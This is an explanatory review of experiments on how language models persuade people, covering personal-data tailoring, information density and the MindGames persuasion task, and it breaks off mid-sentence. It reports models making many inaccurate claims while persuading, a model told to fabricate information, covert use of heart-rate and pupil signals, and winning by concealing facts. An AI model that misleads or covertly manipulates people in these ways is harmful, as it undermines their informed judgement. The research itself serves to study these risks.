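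Without personal data, a conversation moved targets 8.5 points more than the control group, so the data added about 5% to the effect. (The average over all conditions, with and without data, was 9.4 points.) Other changes added much more. Telling the model to rely on information added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version added 3.50 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.59 points, although they found no reliable effect of size among developer-trained models.

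They correctly point out that small effects can still matter when a persuader reaches very many people. But a campaign that could make only one of these changes would do better to rewrite its instructions to the model than to collect data on voters.

Why might personal data add so little? Tailoring can only help if different people respond to different messages. Let $\tau_i(m)$ be the distance that message $m$ would move person $i$. A persuader who knew this for everyone could pick the best message for each person, while a persuader who knew only the averages would have to send everyone the same one. The most that tailoring can add is therefore

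$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_m \tau_i(m)\big] - \max_m \mathbb{E}\big[\tau_i(m)\big]$$

Suppose an argument about cost would move half of the targets 12 points and the other half 6, and an argument about fairness would do the reverse. Using either argument on everyone would move people 9 points on average. Giving each person the argument that works better on them would move them 12, a gain of 3 points. If everyone responded the same way to each argument, tailoring would add nothing.

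Hackenburg and colleagues think their result supports theories in which people differ little in what persuades them. That is plausible, but they measured how well the models' tailoring worked, not how well perfect tailoring would have worked. People may differ a good deal in ways that their age, party and stated reasons don't reveal. Or the models may have had the information they needed and failed to use it, much as early models played Rock, Paper, Scissors badly even when told their partner's next move.

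### Information density

Information density predicted persuasion much better than personalization did. To measure density, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the fact-checkable claims in every message, 466,769 in total. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

The eight strategies produced very different numbers of claims. These are the results from the third experiment, which used only developer-trained models:

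| Strategy | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the basic instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information: present new facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.81 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | 12.4 | +1.87 |
| Debate: combine many kinds of argument | 12.8 | +1.16 |
| Basic: "be as persuasive as you can" | 4.3 | reference |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.80 |
| Norms: stress that others agree | 12.0 | −0.91 |
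| Moral reframing: appeal to the target's values | 2.1 | −1.82 |
| Deep canvassing: draw out the target's views first | 2.4 | −3.47 |

Across all the experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. At that rate, personal data added as much persuasion as about one and a half claims, but the rate varied. In the third experiment, the information strategy produced 17.5 more claims and 2.8 more points of persuasion than the basic instruction, or only 0.16 points per claim. In the second chat of the first experiment, the same comparison gives 0.41 points per claim. Personal data therefore added as much persuasion as one to three claims, in conversations where GPT-4o could make more than 25.

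Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the strategies at random, so the strategies did cause the differences in persuasion. The number of claims may not be the reason, because each instruction also changes much else about a conversation. The norms strategy produced almost three times as many claims as the basic instruction but persuaded people less, perhaps because facts about what other people think are less convincing than facts about the policy. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions overall, and 75% among developer-trained models, so other causes may also have contributed.

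In the two least persuasive strategies, the model was instructed to find out about the target before arguing. These strategies should have done well if persuasion depended mainly on understanding the target. But deep canvassing uses turns for listening, and these conversations had at most ten turns. The models may also be poor canvassers, so the result may reflect how they carried out the strategy more than the value of understanding someone.

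### The loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. The model rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of the fact-checkers (0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

The most persuasive combinations were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. With the same strategy, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. Choosing replies with the reward model also made the researcher-trained models 2.2 percentage points less accurate. Fine-tuning made them 4.9 points more accurate but not detectably more persuasive.

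False claims might persuade people better than true ones, or a model that makes more claims might run out of true ones. To help distinguish these explanations, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information in some conversations. It was no more persuasive than when it followed the ordinary information strategy; the estimate was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether fabrication makes the model more persuasive. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Among those with the same number of claims, the ones with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive.

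Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making many claims. This affects whether it counts as deception, because a false claim is deceptive only if the model is trying to cause a false belief, and most of these models were not instructed to mislead anyone about the facts. False claims can mislead listeners either way. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive model, strategy, training and use of personal data moves people 15.9 points, or 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

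### Earlier tests of microtargeting

Political microtargeting, or tailoring a message to its recipient's traits, worried people long before chatbots could do it. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claiming to have used it in the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. In 2024, Hackenburg and Margetts tested microtargeting with GPT-4. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but the microtargeted ones were not necessarily better than good generic ones.

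Lisa Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University extended this test to conversations in a study published in 2025. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes two experiments with nearly 3,700 adults in the United States, one on immigration and one on what schools teach. A model argued against each target's existing view in one of four ways:

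- a single generic message
- a single message that drew on the target's demographic data
- a debate of six turns
- a motivational interview, in which the model asked questions meant to help targets persuade themselves.

Targets moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the tailored message nor either kind of conversation beat the generic message, and the motivational interview was often the least effective.

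The tailoring result is consistent with a gain of 0.43 points, which an experiment of this size could not have detected. The result for conversations is harder to reconcile with the larger study, in which conversations were more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The difference may be due to the arguments used. Argyle and colleagues checked that all four treatments made the same core claims and differed only in presentation. Hackenburg and colleagues did not restrict their models' claims, and a conversation of several turns has room for many more of them than a 200-word message. If conversations persuade mainly by delivering more information, they should lose their advantage when the information is held constant.

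However, holding the arguments constant rules out choosing a different argument for each person, which is probably what a campaigner would do with personal data.

### Conversations with voters

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied conversations about real elections in three countries. In the United States, models argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election. The manuscript sent to the journal's referees, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, reported shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, about a third of which remained more than a month later. Politeness, factual arguments and personalized replies were each associated with greater persuasion.

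The finding about personalized replies does not necessarily contradict the small gain from personal data, because the two studies measured different things. Lin and colleagues rated how personalized the conversations were and did not assign personalization at random. A voter who explains at length why she is undecided lets the model personalize its replies much more than a voter who types "ok" to everything, and she is probably also easier to persuade. If so, personalization would be correlated with persuasion even if it had no effect. One of the referees objected to the analysis of strategies for the same reason and asked for experiments that assign the strategies at random.

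The news article *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) wrongly presents the studies by Lin and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues as both showing that models persuade with large amounts of information and not by tailoring. Only Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned whether the model tailored its messages. Lin and colleagues did test the role of facts by forbidding the model to use them in some conversations, but the ban may also make the model argue worse in other ways.

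The voters also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so people who meet a persuasive chatbot without warning may react differently.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments are now old. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer ones with 19,145 participants in August and November 2025. The models argued about a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, the models raised the share of people who agreed with the position they argued on immigration by 20.3 percentage points relative to a placebo group, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video.

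Chen and colleagues did not randomize personal data, so they can't say whether newer models use it better. They did test the information strategy, using the same wording as Hackenburg and colleagues. Each figure below comes from the second experiment and is the increase, compared with a placebo group, in the share of people who ended up on the model's side.

| Model | Basic instruction (percentage points) | Information strategy (percentage points) |
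|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The information strategy gave no advantage on average. The drop for GPT-5 is the most convincing part of this result, because GPT-4.1 showed a smaller drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7 points. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates.

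To find out why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations on the use of ten strategies. Using sources, evidence and numbers had no detectable association with persuasion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the basic instruction. These ratings have the same weakness as those of Lin and colleagues, because a model may suggest calling a representative only after the target has already been persuaded.

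These results give reason to doubt that more facts always make a model more persuasive. They don't overturn the link between information density and persuasion, because they cover two issues instead of 707 and rate how prominent evidence was in a conversation instead of counting the claims. In the later study of expert persuaders, which used still newer models, information density again explained the AI's advantage. But the estimate that personal data are worth one to three claims applies to the models of early 2025 and may not hold for newer ones.

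### Why the debate experiment seemed to find more

The 0.43-point gain is best compared with the 48.7% increase in odds between GPT-4 with and without personal data in the debates of Salvi and colleagues. Their better-known figure of 81.2% also includes the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4, which accounts for most of its contrast with the 0.43 points.

The units also differ, since one figure is a percentage change in odds on a five-point scale and the other is in points out of 100. A rough conversion to standard deviations makes them comparable. The formula that Dalmiere and colleagues used for the 81.2% converts the 48.7% to about 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.45. For the larger study, we can use the standard errors to estimate $\sigma$, the standard deviation of people's final views after accounting for their starting views. With $N$ people in two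 equal groups, the standard error of a difference is about $2\sigma/\sqrt N$. The second GPT-4o chat had a standard error of 0.20 with about 25,650 people, which gives $\sigma \approx 16$ points. A gain of 0.43 points is then $0.43/16 \approx 0.03$ standard deviations.

The best estimate from the debates is about eight times as large, but 0.03 lies inside their interval, so the two experiments are compatible. The larger one is far more precise. If Hackenburg and colleagues had compared only 300 conversations, as Salvi and colleagues did, their margin of error would have been about 3.6 points, too large to detect an effect of 0.43 points.

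There may also be a real difference between the studies, and the conversations are a more likely source of it than the data. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 six demographic facts, while Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models the target's own reasons and, in the later experiments, much more. But people in the debates argued for a randomly assigned side, so what they wrote revealed little about their real views, whereas people in the larger study spoke for themselves. A model without personal data could learn within a turn or two that a target was worried about heating bills, which is the sort of information it would have found in the written explanation. Even short replies can reveal this much. In both experiments by Chen and colleagues, the typical target typed only 68 words.

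GPT-4 also had to keep to a sentence or two at each stage of the debates. Personal data might help more under such a limit, because a persuader who can make only three or four points has to choose them well, while one who can make 25 is likely to include something that matters to almost anyone. None of these studies has tested this.

If live conversation makes personal data redundant, the data should help most in single messages, where the target reveals nothing. Neither Argyle and colleagues nor Hackenburg and Margetts found any sign of this, although their experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

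The 0.43-point figure is limited evidence about functional theory of mind, because the models without personal data could still adapt to everything the target said. It measures the value of knowing about someone in advance, not the value of adapting to them. Measuring the effect of adapting would require a different control group, such as targets who receive replies the model wrote for somebody else with the same starting view.

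## Which kinds of personal knowledge help a persuader

In the large political experiments, most of the models that had personal data received several kinds at once, so the average gain of 0.43 points doesn't show which kind is useful. In smaller experiments, models received more specific knowledge, such as one personality trait, a person's hobbies or their heart rate. Correct knowledge helped in some of these experiments but not in others, and wrong knowledge sometimes did harm.

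### Personality, and why the comparison group matters

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write ads for people with particular personalities. The prompts were very short. One asked for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants saw both ads, marked which they found more effective on a scale with one ad at each end, and took a personality test.

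Among 120 participants, people who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion preferred the ad written for extraverts by 0.40 standard deviations more. The corresponding figures were 0.36 for openness to experience and 0.29 for conscientiousness, while agreeableness had no detectable effect. In a repeat with 471 people, the pattern was the same but the effects were smaller (0.29 for extraversion). Telling people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

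This design compares an ad that matches the reader with one that matches the opposite sort of reader, so it doesn't show whether a matching ad works better than an ordinary one. Suppose everyone rates an ordinary phone ad 5 out of 7. Extraverts rate the ad written for extraverts 4.5 and the ad written for introverts 3.5, and introverts do the reverse. The matching ad scores a full point higher than the mismatched one, but the advertiser would do better to show everyone the ordinary ad.

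If $M$, $W$ and $G$ are the effects of a matched, a wrongly matched and a generic message, then

$$M - W = (M - G) + (G - W)$$

In the example, this is $1 = -0.5 + 1.5$. Only $M - G$ measures the benefit of tailoring. The rest is the harm a message does when it reaches the wrong person, which a persuader can avoid by not tailoring.

Matz and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their last study included generic ads. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad tailored to their most extreme trait. For a weekend in Rome, people who first saw a tailored ad rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one, and they were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, and neither was statistically significant. Matz and colleagues suggest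 that a trip offers more to tailor than a pair of shoes.

Even the result for Rome may overstate the value of tailoring, because the prompt for the generic ads was only "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome". In the article's examples, all three tailored ads are longer and more detailed than the generic one.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had models rewrite real political ads for people high or low in openness. About 800 people rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more persuasive when the ads matched their own openness. The effect was smaller and not quite significant for GPT-3's versions. Both experiments compared matched ads with mismatched ones and included no generic ad. A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, also compared matched ads with mismatched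 ones. Much of the research in this area never tested individualized messages against generic ones, although the Kellogg Insight magazine article *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes the common theme of the research as individualized messages beating generic ones.

### Demographics

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, included all three kinds of message. GPT-4 wrote political messages of about 200 words while participants waited. It tailored some to the reader's real demographic and political attributes, tailored others to false ones, and left the rest untailored. The table gives the persuasive effect of each in percentage points.

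| Issue | Correct tailoring | Wrong tailoring | No tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The NATO results show that the phone example is realistic. Correctly tailored messages beat wrongly tailored ones by 4.66 points, which would have looked like a clear success in a study without generic messages. But correctly tailored messages did 2.75 points worse than generic ones, and wrongly tailored messages did 7.41 points worse than generic ones. On average across the issues, correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly from either wrongly tailored or generic ones.

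Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't help either. It received between one and nine attributes, and each additional one added an estimated 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replying to two of the researchers behind the personality studies, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024, *Reply to Teeny and Matz*) agreed that their result doesn't rule out effective tailoring by AI, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

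In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested demographic tailoring with real but very small donations. They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Each participant read six posts, one for each combination of writer (human or model) and tailoring (correct, wrong or none). Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The wrongly tailored posts were meant for roughly the opposite person, so an older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, would see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

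In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts had no significant advantage over generic ones. Wrong tailoring reduced donations, and those posts' share of the donated money was 3.8 percentage points smaller than that of correctly tailored posts. In the second experiment, with 642 people, correct tailoring helped. Correctly tailored posts each received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones.

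The gain in the second experiment is weak evidence about language models, because Caffier and colleagues reused the model's posts from the first. The human posts were new, and this time their writers wrote for people like themselves. The reported gain averages over human and model posts, so it may come from better human tailoring, a different sample of readers or chance, but not from better tailoring by the model.

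### Beliefs about the topic

Knowing what a target already thinks about an issue may help a persuader more than knowing the target's age and gender. *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of knowledge in live conversations about genetically modified food. The researchers assigned 813 people in China to one of four versions of a chatbot built on the model DeepSeek-V3. Attitudes across all four groups rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale.

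| What the chatbot knew | Extra gain over the generic chatbot (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.060 | 0.49 |
| How risky the person thought the food was | 0.107 | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.193 | 0.03 |

The results don't establish Xi and colleagues' conclusion that tailoring works only when it combines demographics with beliefs. The two separate gains add up to 0.167, so the combined gain of 0.193 is about what we would expect if each kind of knowledge contributed a little on its own. The combined version's gain is 0.086 points larger than that of the version given only risk perceptions, a difference smaller than the standard error of either estimate. And with three tailored versions to test, a p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

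They also report that the combination worked mainly on people who already viewed the food favourably. The gain was 0.263 points for these 257 people and a non-significant 0.157 points for the other 556. But the difference between the two gains is again small compared with its uncertainty.

As in the large political experiments, the chatbot without a profile could still get information about its targets from the conversation, because everyone began by telling it their main concerns about the food.

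### Jobs and hobbies

A persuader can also use what it knows about someone to change how it frames an argument without changing the content. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier and whose experts recommended setting aside money to cover risks. Participants then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

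The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. For half of the participants, it explained the arguments with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies, and said that it was doing so. Independently of this, half of all participants got a warm assistant that used greetings, praise and emojis. Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion as the fall in participants' confidence in the experts on a 0–100 scale.

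The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only analogies reduced its effect by 7.1 points, and adding only warmth reduced it by 7.2. The assistant with both was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The analogies may have diluted the arguments. They made answers about 21 words longer but added nothing about the flood budget. Dilution would fit the earlier evidence that information density matters more than tailoring. However, the warm assistant's answers grew by the same amount, and analogies did not make it less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references seem natural from a friendly assistant and odd from a neutral one, but they didn't test this.

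Participants knew nothing about the city beforehand, so they had no existing objections for the assistant to discover and answer. The experiment shows that personal framing can backfire, but it does not show that knowing someone's background is useless for choosing arguments.

### Past conversations

Commercial chatbots increasingly store information about their users. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a model about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's model received summaries of the previous days' conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life and personality, and the third group's model received no information about them. The models were giving advice and had no view to promote, so the study measures influence more than persuasion.

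People noticed the personalization, but it had little effect on how they responded. They felt no closer to a personalized model, found it no more competent or creepy, and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it in a test of over-reliance. Jake Teeny, who worked on the personality studies, warns in Kellogg Insight, however, that heavy tailoring may seem invasive. Closeness and perceived competence grew over the five days in all three groups.

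After the first session, people with personalized models were less willing to take the advice than people without personalization, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may be put off by a model that seems to know them before building any rapport. That can't explain the result for the memory group, whose model had nothing to remember on the first day. But this model already had instructions on how to personalize, which Akbulut and colleagues note may have changed its advice. The survey group's willingness then rose faster than the non-personalized group's, and the gap narrowed.

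### Heart rate and pupil size

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a model information that people did not choose to reveal. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the model received figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only after their second conversation.

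While the sensing was secret, participants rated the model's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Over all four conversations, their attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position when it had the signals (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). Attitudes moved at least one point towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

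These effects are large, but the sample is tiny, and Wei and colleagues turned on the signals and the instructions together. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the signals. So the signals did affect the replies, but this doesn't show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly.

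The model also asked questions less often when it had the signals. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it didn't have them. Perhaps it was more persuasive because it asserted more and asked less. Sending it another participant's heart rate would help to test this. If it persuaded people just as well, the signals would have worked by changing its style rather than by informing it about the person.

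### Inferring a profile from what people write

In most of these experiments, researchers gave the model the personal information, but outside the laboratory a model may be able to infer it. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 327 studies, which found that many demographic traits can be reliably inferred from people's digital traces. They also cite a study in which a computer used 300 Facebook likes to judge people's personalities more accurately than their spouses did. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even fairly simple programs can infer sensitive attributes from Reddit comments that don't state them.

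Conversations with chatbots are an especially rich source of personal information. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) summarizes research finding that language models can infer sensitive attributes from users' text and images, and personality traits from their chats, and that these leaks add up over repeated conversations. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a way to track this build-up. After every five sessions, a model reads everything an assistant has remembered about a user and picks the most likely value for each of 24 attributes, or answers "undetermined".

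Memory may also lead people to reveal more. Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in participants' messages and found that the count rose faster over the five days if the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants didn't report disclosing more.

Being able to infer a trait doesn't mean that using it will persuade anyone, and inferred profiles contain mistakes. If a profile is right with probability $p$, tailoring beats a generic message only when

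$$p\,(M - G) > (1 - p)\,(G - W)$$

If correct tailoring gains 1 point over a generic message and wrong tailoring loses 3, the profile must be right more than 75% of the time for tailoring to help on average. Real mistakes probably reduce persuasion less than those in the donation experiments, where the wrong profile was close to the opposite of the right one. But in several of these studies, correct tailoring had no advantage over a generic message, so even a perfect profile would not have helped.

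### Liking a message and changing one's mind

People can find a message persuasive without changing their minds. One of Wei and colleagues' participants thought the model's points were "quite valid" but kept the same view. Once participants knew about the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no sign of a similar fall in attitude change.

Ratings are also the main evidence for personality matching. When Matz and colleagues showed 320 people only one version of each message, matching still raised the messages' rated effectiveness but had no detectable effect on how much people would pay for an iPhone or donate to a politician. Simchon and colleagues estimate that matching ads to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. However, they count anyone who rates an ad above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale as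 persuaded, and they didn't measure whether political views changed.

Tailoring can also change behaviour without raising ratings. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, tailored posts raised more money than generic ones, yet readers rated the model's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic posts (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7).

Yazan and colleagues also found that tailoring changed how much people doubted the experts but did not detectably change their decisions or their trust in the assistant. Of the people who had first approved the experts' budget, 54 to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, with no detectable difference between the four versions.

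### Stereotypes and individuals

Most of the successful tailoring in these studies required only a stereotype. To write an ad for an extravert, a model needs only a general idea of what extraverts like, without information about the particular reader. The donation appeals were similar, since the model wrote them in advance for whole groups. Matz and colleagues originally planned to use people's full personality profiles, but ChatGPT tended to write one sentence for each trait instead of combining the traits, so they gave it a single trait per person.

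Models' reliance on stereotypes may also explain why tailoring often fails. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that training on human feedback can push a model towards the most common opinion in a group, so that it writes to all Democrats as if they agreed. Such a message may put off a reader who doesn't fit the pattern, even if every fact in the reader's profile is correct.

The heart-rate experiment is the most likely case of adaptation to an individual, because a group stereotype could not supply signals that change from turn to turn. But the experiment does not show whether the content of those signals mattered. The chatbot that knew both demographics and risk perceptions may only have been using a narrower stereotype, such as that of a young city-dweller who distrusts modified food. The memory-based adviser clearly had information about the individual, but its advice was no better received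 as a result.

A prediction task provides better evidence that knowledge about an individual can be useful. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, trained a system to search a person's old Reddit posts for information relevant to an argument. With the resulting profiles, Llama-3.3 70B got better at predicting which comments would change that person's view. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 33% to 47%. The most useful information varied by topic, and unsuitable profiles made predictions worse. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 25% to about 11% or less with three older methods of summarizing a person's history. These results show a gain in literal theory of mind, but Park and colleagues did not test whether a persuader could use such profiles to change more minds.

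## Persuasion tasks that can only be won by learning what the target knows and wants

Knowing about the target may have added so little in these experiments partly because a good general argument persuades many people, whatever they believe. To test whether a model can learn about a specific target and use what it learns, researchers need a task in which general arguments fail. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a task, a game called MindGames. In a follow-up, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 almost never persuaded a simple program whose knowledge and wants it had to discover for itself, but it persuaded people at least as often as human persuaders did.

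### Planning theory of mind

To persuade a friend to go vegan, it helps to find out first whether the friend cares about animals, worries about the environment or cooks a lot. The persuader can then imagine how the friend would react to different arguments and pick the most promising one. This is planning theory of mind, which means using a causal model of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change what they do. The idea comes from the psychologists Mark Ho, Rebecca Saxe and Fiery Cushman.

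A child can pass the Maxi test by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this *associative* theory of mind, a learned link between cues about someone's mind and what the person then does. *Causal* theory of mind is the understanding that beliefs and wants produce the behaviour. It is useful to someone who wants to change what Maxi does. With the rule alone, a child can predict only that he will go to the blue cupboard, but a child who understands that a belief is sending him there can also work out that telling him the chocolate was moved would send him to the green one.

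### How the game works

In MindGames, a persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on three things. In the game about AI policy, these are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. (The other games are about the Moon, ocean energy, education and school lunches.) The persuader knows how each proposal affects each thing, which makes nine facts, and the target knows only five of them.

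The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things. It values proposal $p$ at

$$U(p) = \sum_{i} v_i\, e_i(p)$$

where $v_i$ is 1 for something it likes, −1 for something it dislikes and 0 otherwise, and $e_i(p)$ is 1 for an increase, −1 for a decrease and 0 for no effect. The sum covers only the facts that the target knows. It chooses the proposal with the highest value, and in a tie it keeps the one it preferred first.

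The persuader has eight messages of up to 300 characters each to persuade the target to choose a particular proposal. In Moore and colleagues' worked example, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, and the target likes safety, speed and trust.

| Proposal | Facts the target lacks | Value at the start | After the two useful facts | After all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Increases speed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
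| B | Increases speed; increases trust | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | Decreases safety | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The target starts out preferring C. To win, the persuader has to disclose that A increases speed and that C decreases safety. With only one of these facts, the target would stay with C, because the first only raises A to a tie with C and the second only lowers C to a tie with A and B. Disclosing everything also fails, because B is the best proposal for this target.

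The persuader therefore wins by hiding how good B is. This is deception by concealment, even if everything the persuader says is true.

All the games have this structure, but the facts and the target's preferences vary, so no script works every time. In another game, the target might dislike fast development, and the sentence that persuaded it to favor A in the example would turn it against A.

A persuader who disclosed facts at random would rarely win. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. If the persuader makes $n$ random disclosures, possibly repeating some, the probability of winning is

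$$\frac{7^{n} - 2\cdot 6^{n} + 5^{n}}{9^{n}}$$

Of the $9^n$ possible sequences of disclosures, $7^n$ avoid both harmful facts. For each of the two necessary facts, $6^n$ of these leave it out and so lose. Subtracting $6^n$ twice double-counts the $5^n$ sequences that leave out both necessary facts, so the formula adds them back once. The result peaks at 7.5%, when $n = 6$.

In *revealed* games, the persuader sees what the target likes and which facts it knows, so one well-chosen message can win. In *hidden* games, the persuader has to find these things out, usually by asking, before it knows which facts to disclose.

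### A target that only answers questions

In the first experiments, the target was a scripted program. GPT-4o sorted each of the persuader's messages into disclosed facts and questions. The program repeated the facts, truthfully answered questions about its knowledge and preferences, and gave no other information. It treated every disclosed fact as true, and no other kind of appeal could persuade it.

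In the 2025 study, 124 people played about 200 games of each kind and earned an extra dollar for each win. They won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games, but its win rate in the hidden ones was not reliably above 10%, the threshold that Moore and colleagues set for chance. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70% of the revealed games, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% or less. All these models did about as badly as o1-preview in the hidden games.

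For the 2026 study, Moore and colleagues tested the April 2025 version of o3 and compared it with the same human results. o3 won 65% of the revealed games and 5% or 6% of the hidden ones (the paper gives both figures for the hidden games).

In the hidden games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.4 facts. A persuader can't take back a fact after disclosing it. In one published game, o3 began by telling the program that A would speed up development and increase trust. Both counted against A under the program's preferences. o3 didn't ask about these preferences until its fourth message, and after hearing the answer it went on arguing that faster progress was a good thing.

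The earlier study found the same pattern in o1-preview. The model disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. In about an eighth of hidden games, it disclosed so much that it could no longer win, which almost never happened in revealed games.

Some human participants won every game they played, but many could not do the task, and some never won. Oddly, participants did no better when they could see what the target knew and wanted. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants struggled to understand the instructions, and the game requires players to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information.

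### Human targets

In the second experiment of the 2026 study, people replaced the program as targets. Each target received a set of likes and dislikes, knew five of the nine facts, and earned a dollar for each game in which they chose the best proposal. In the third experiment, the targets used their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey. A persuader could now also win by changing what the target cared about.

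The table gives the share of games in which the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, hidden | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 5–6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

With human targets, o3 did significantly better than human persuaders in the revealed games of both experiments. In the hidden games, the differences were not significant, but o3 clearly no longer had the disadvantage it had shown against the program.

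It didn't get there by asking more questions. These are the averages for hidden games:

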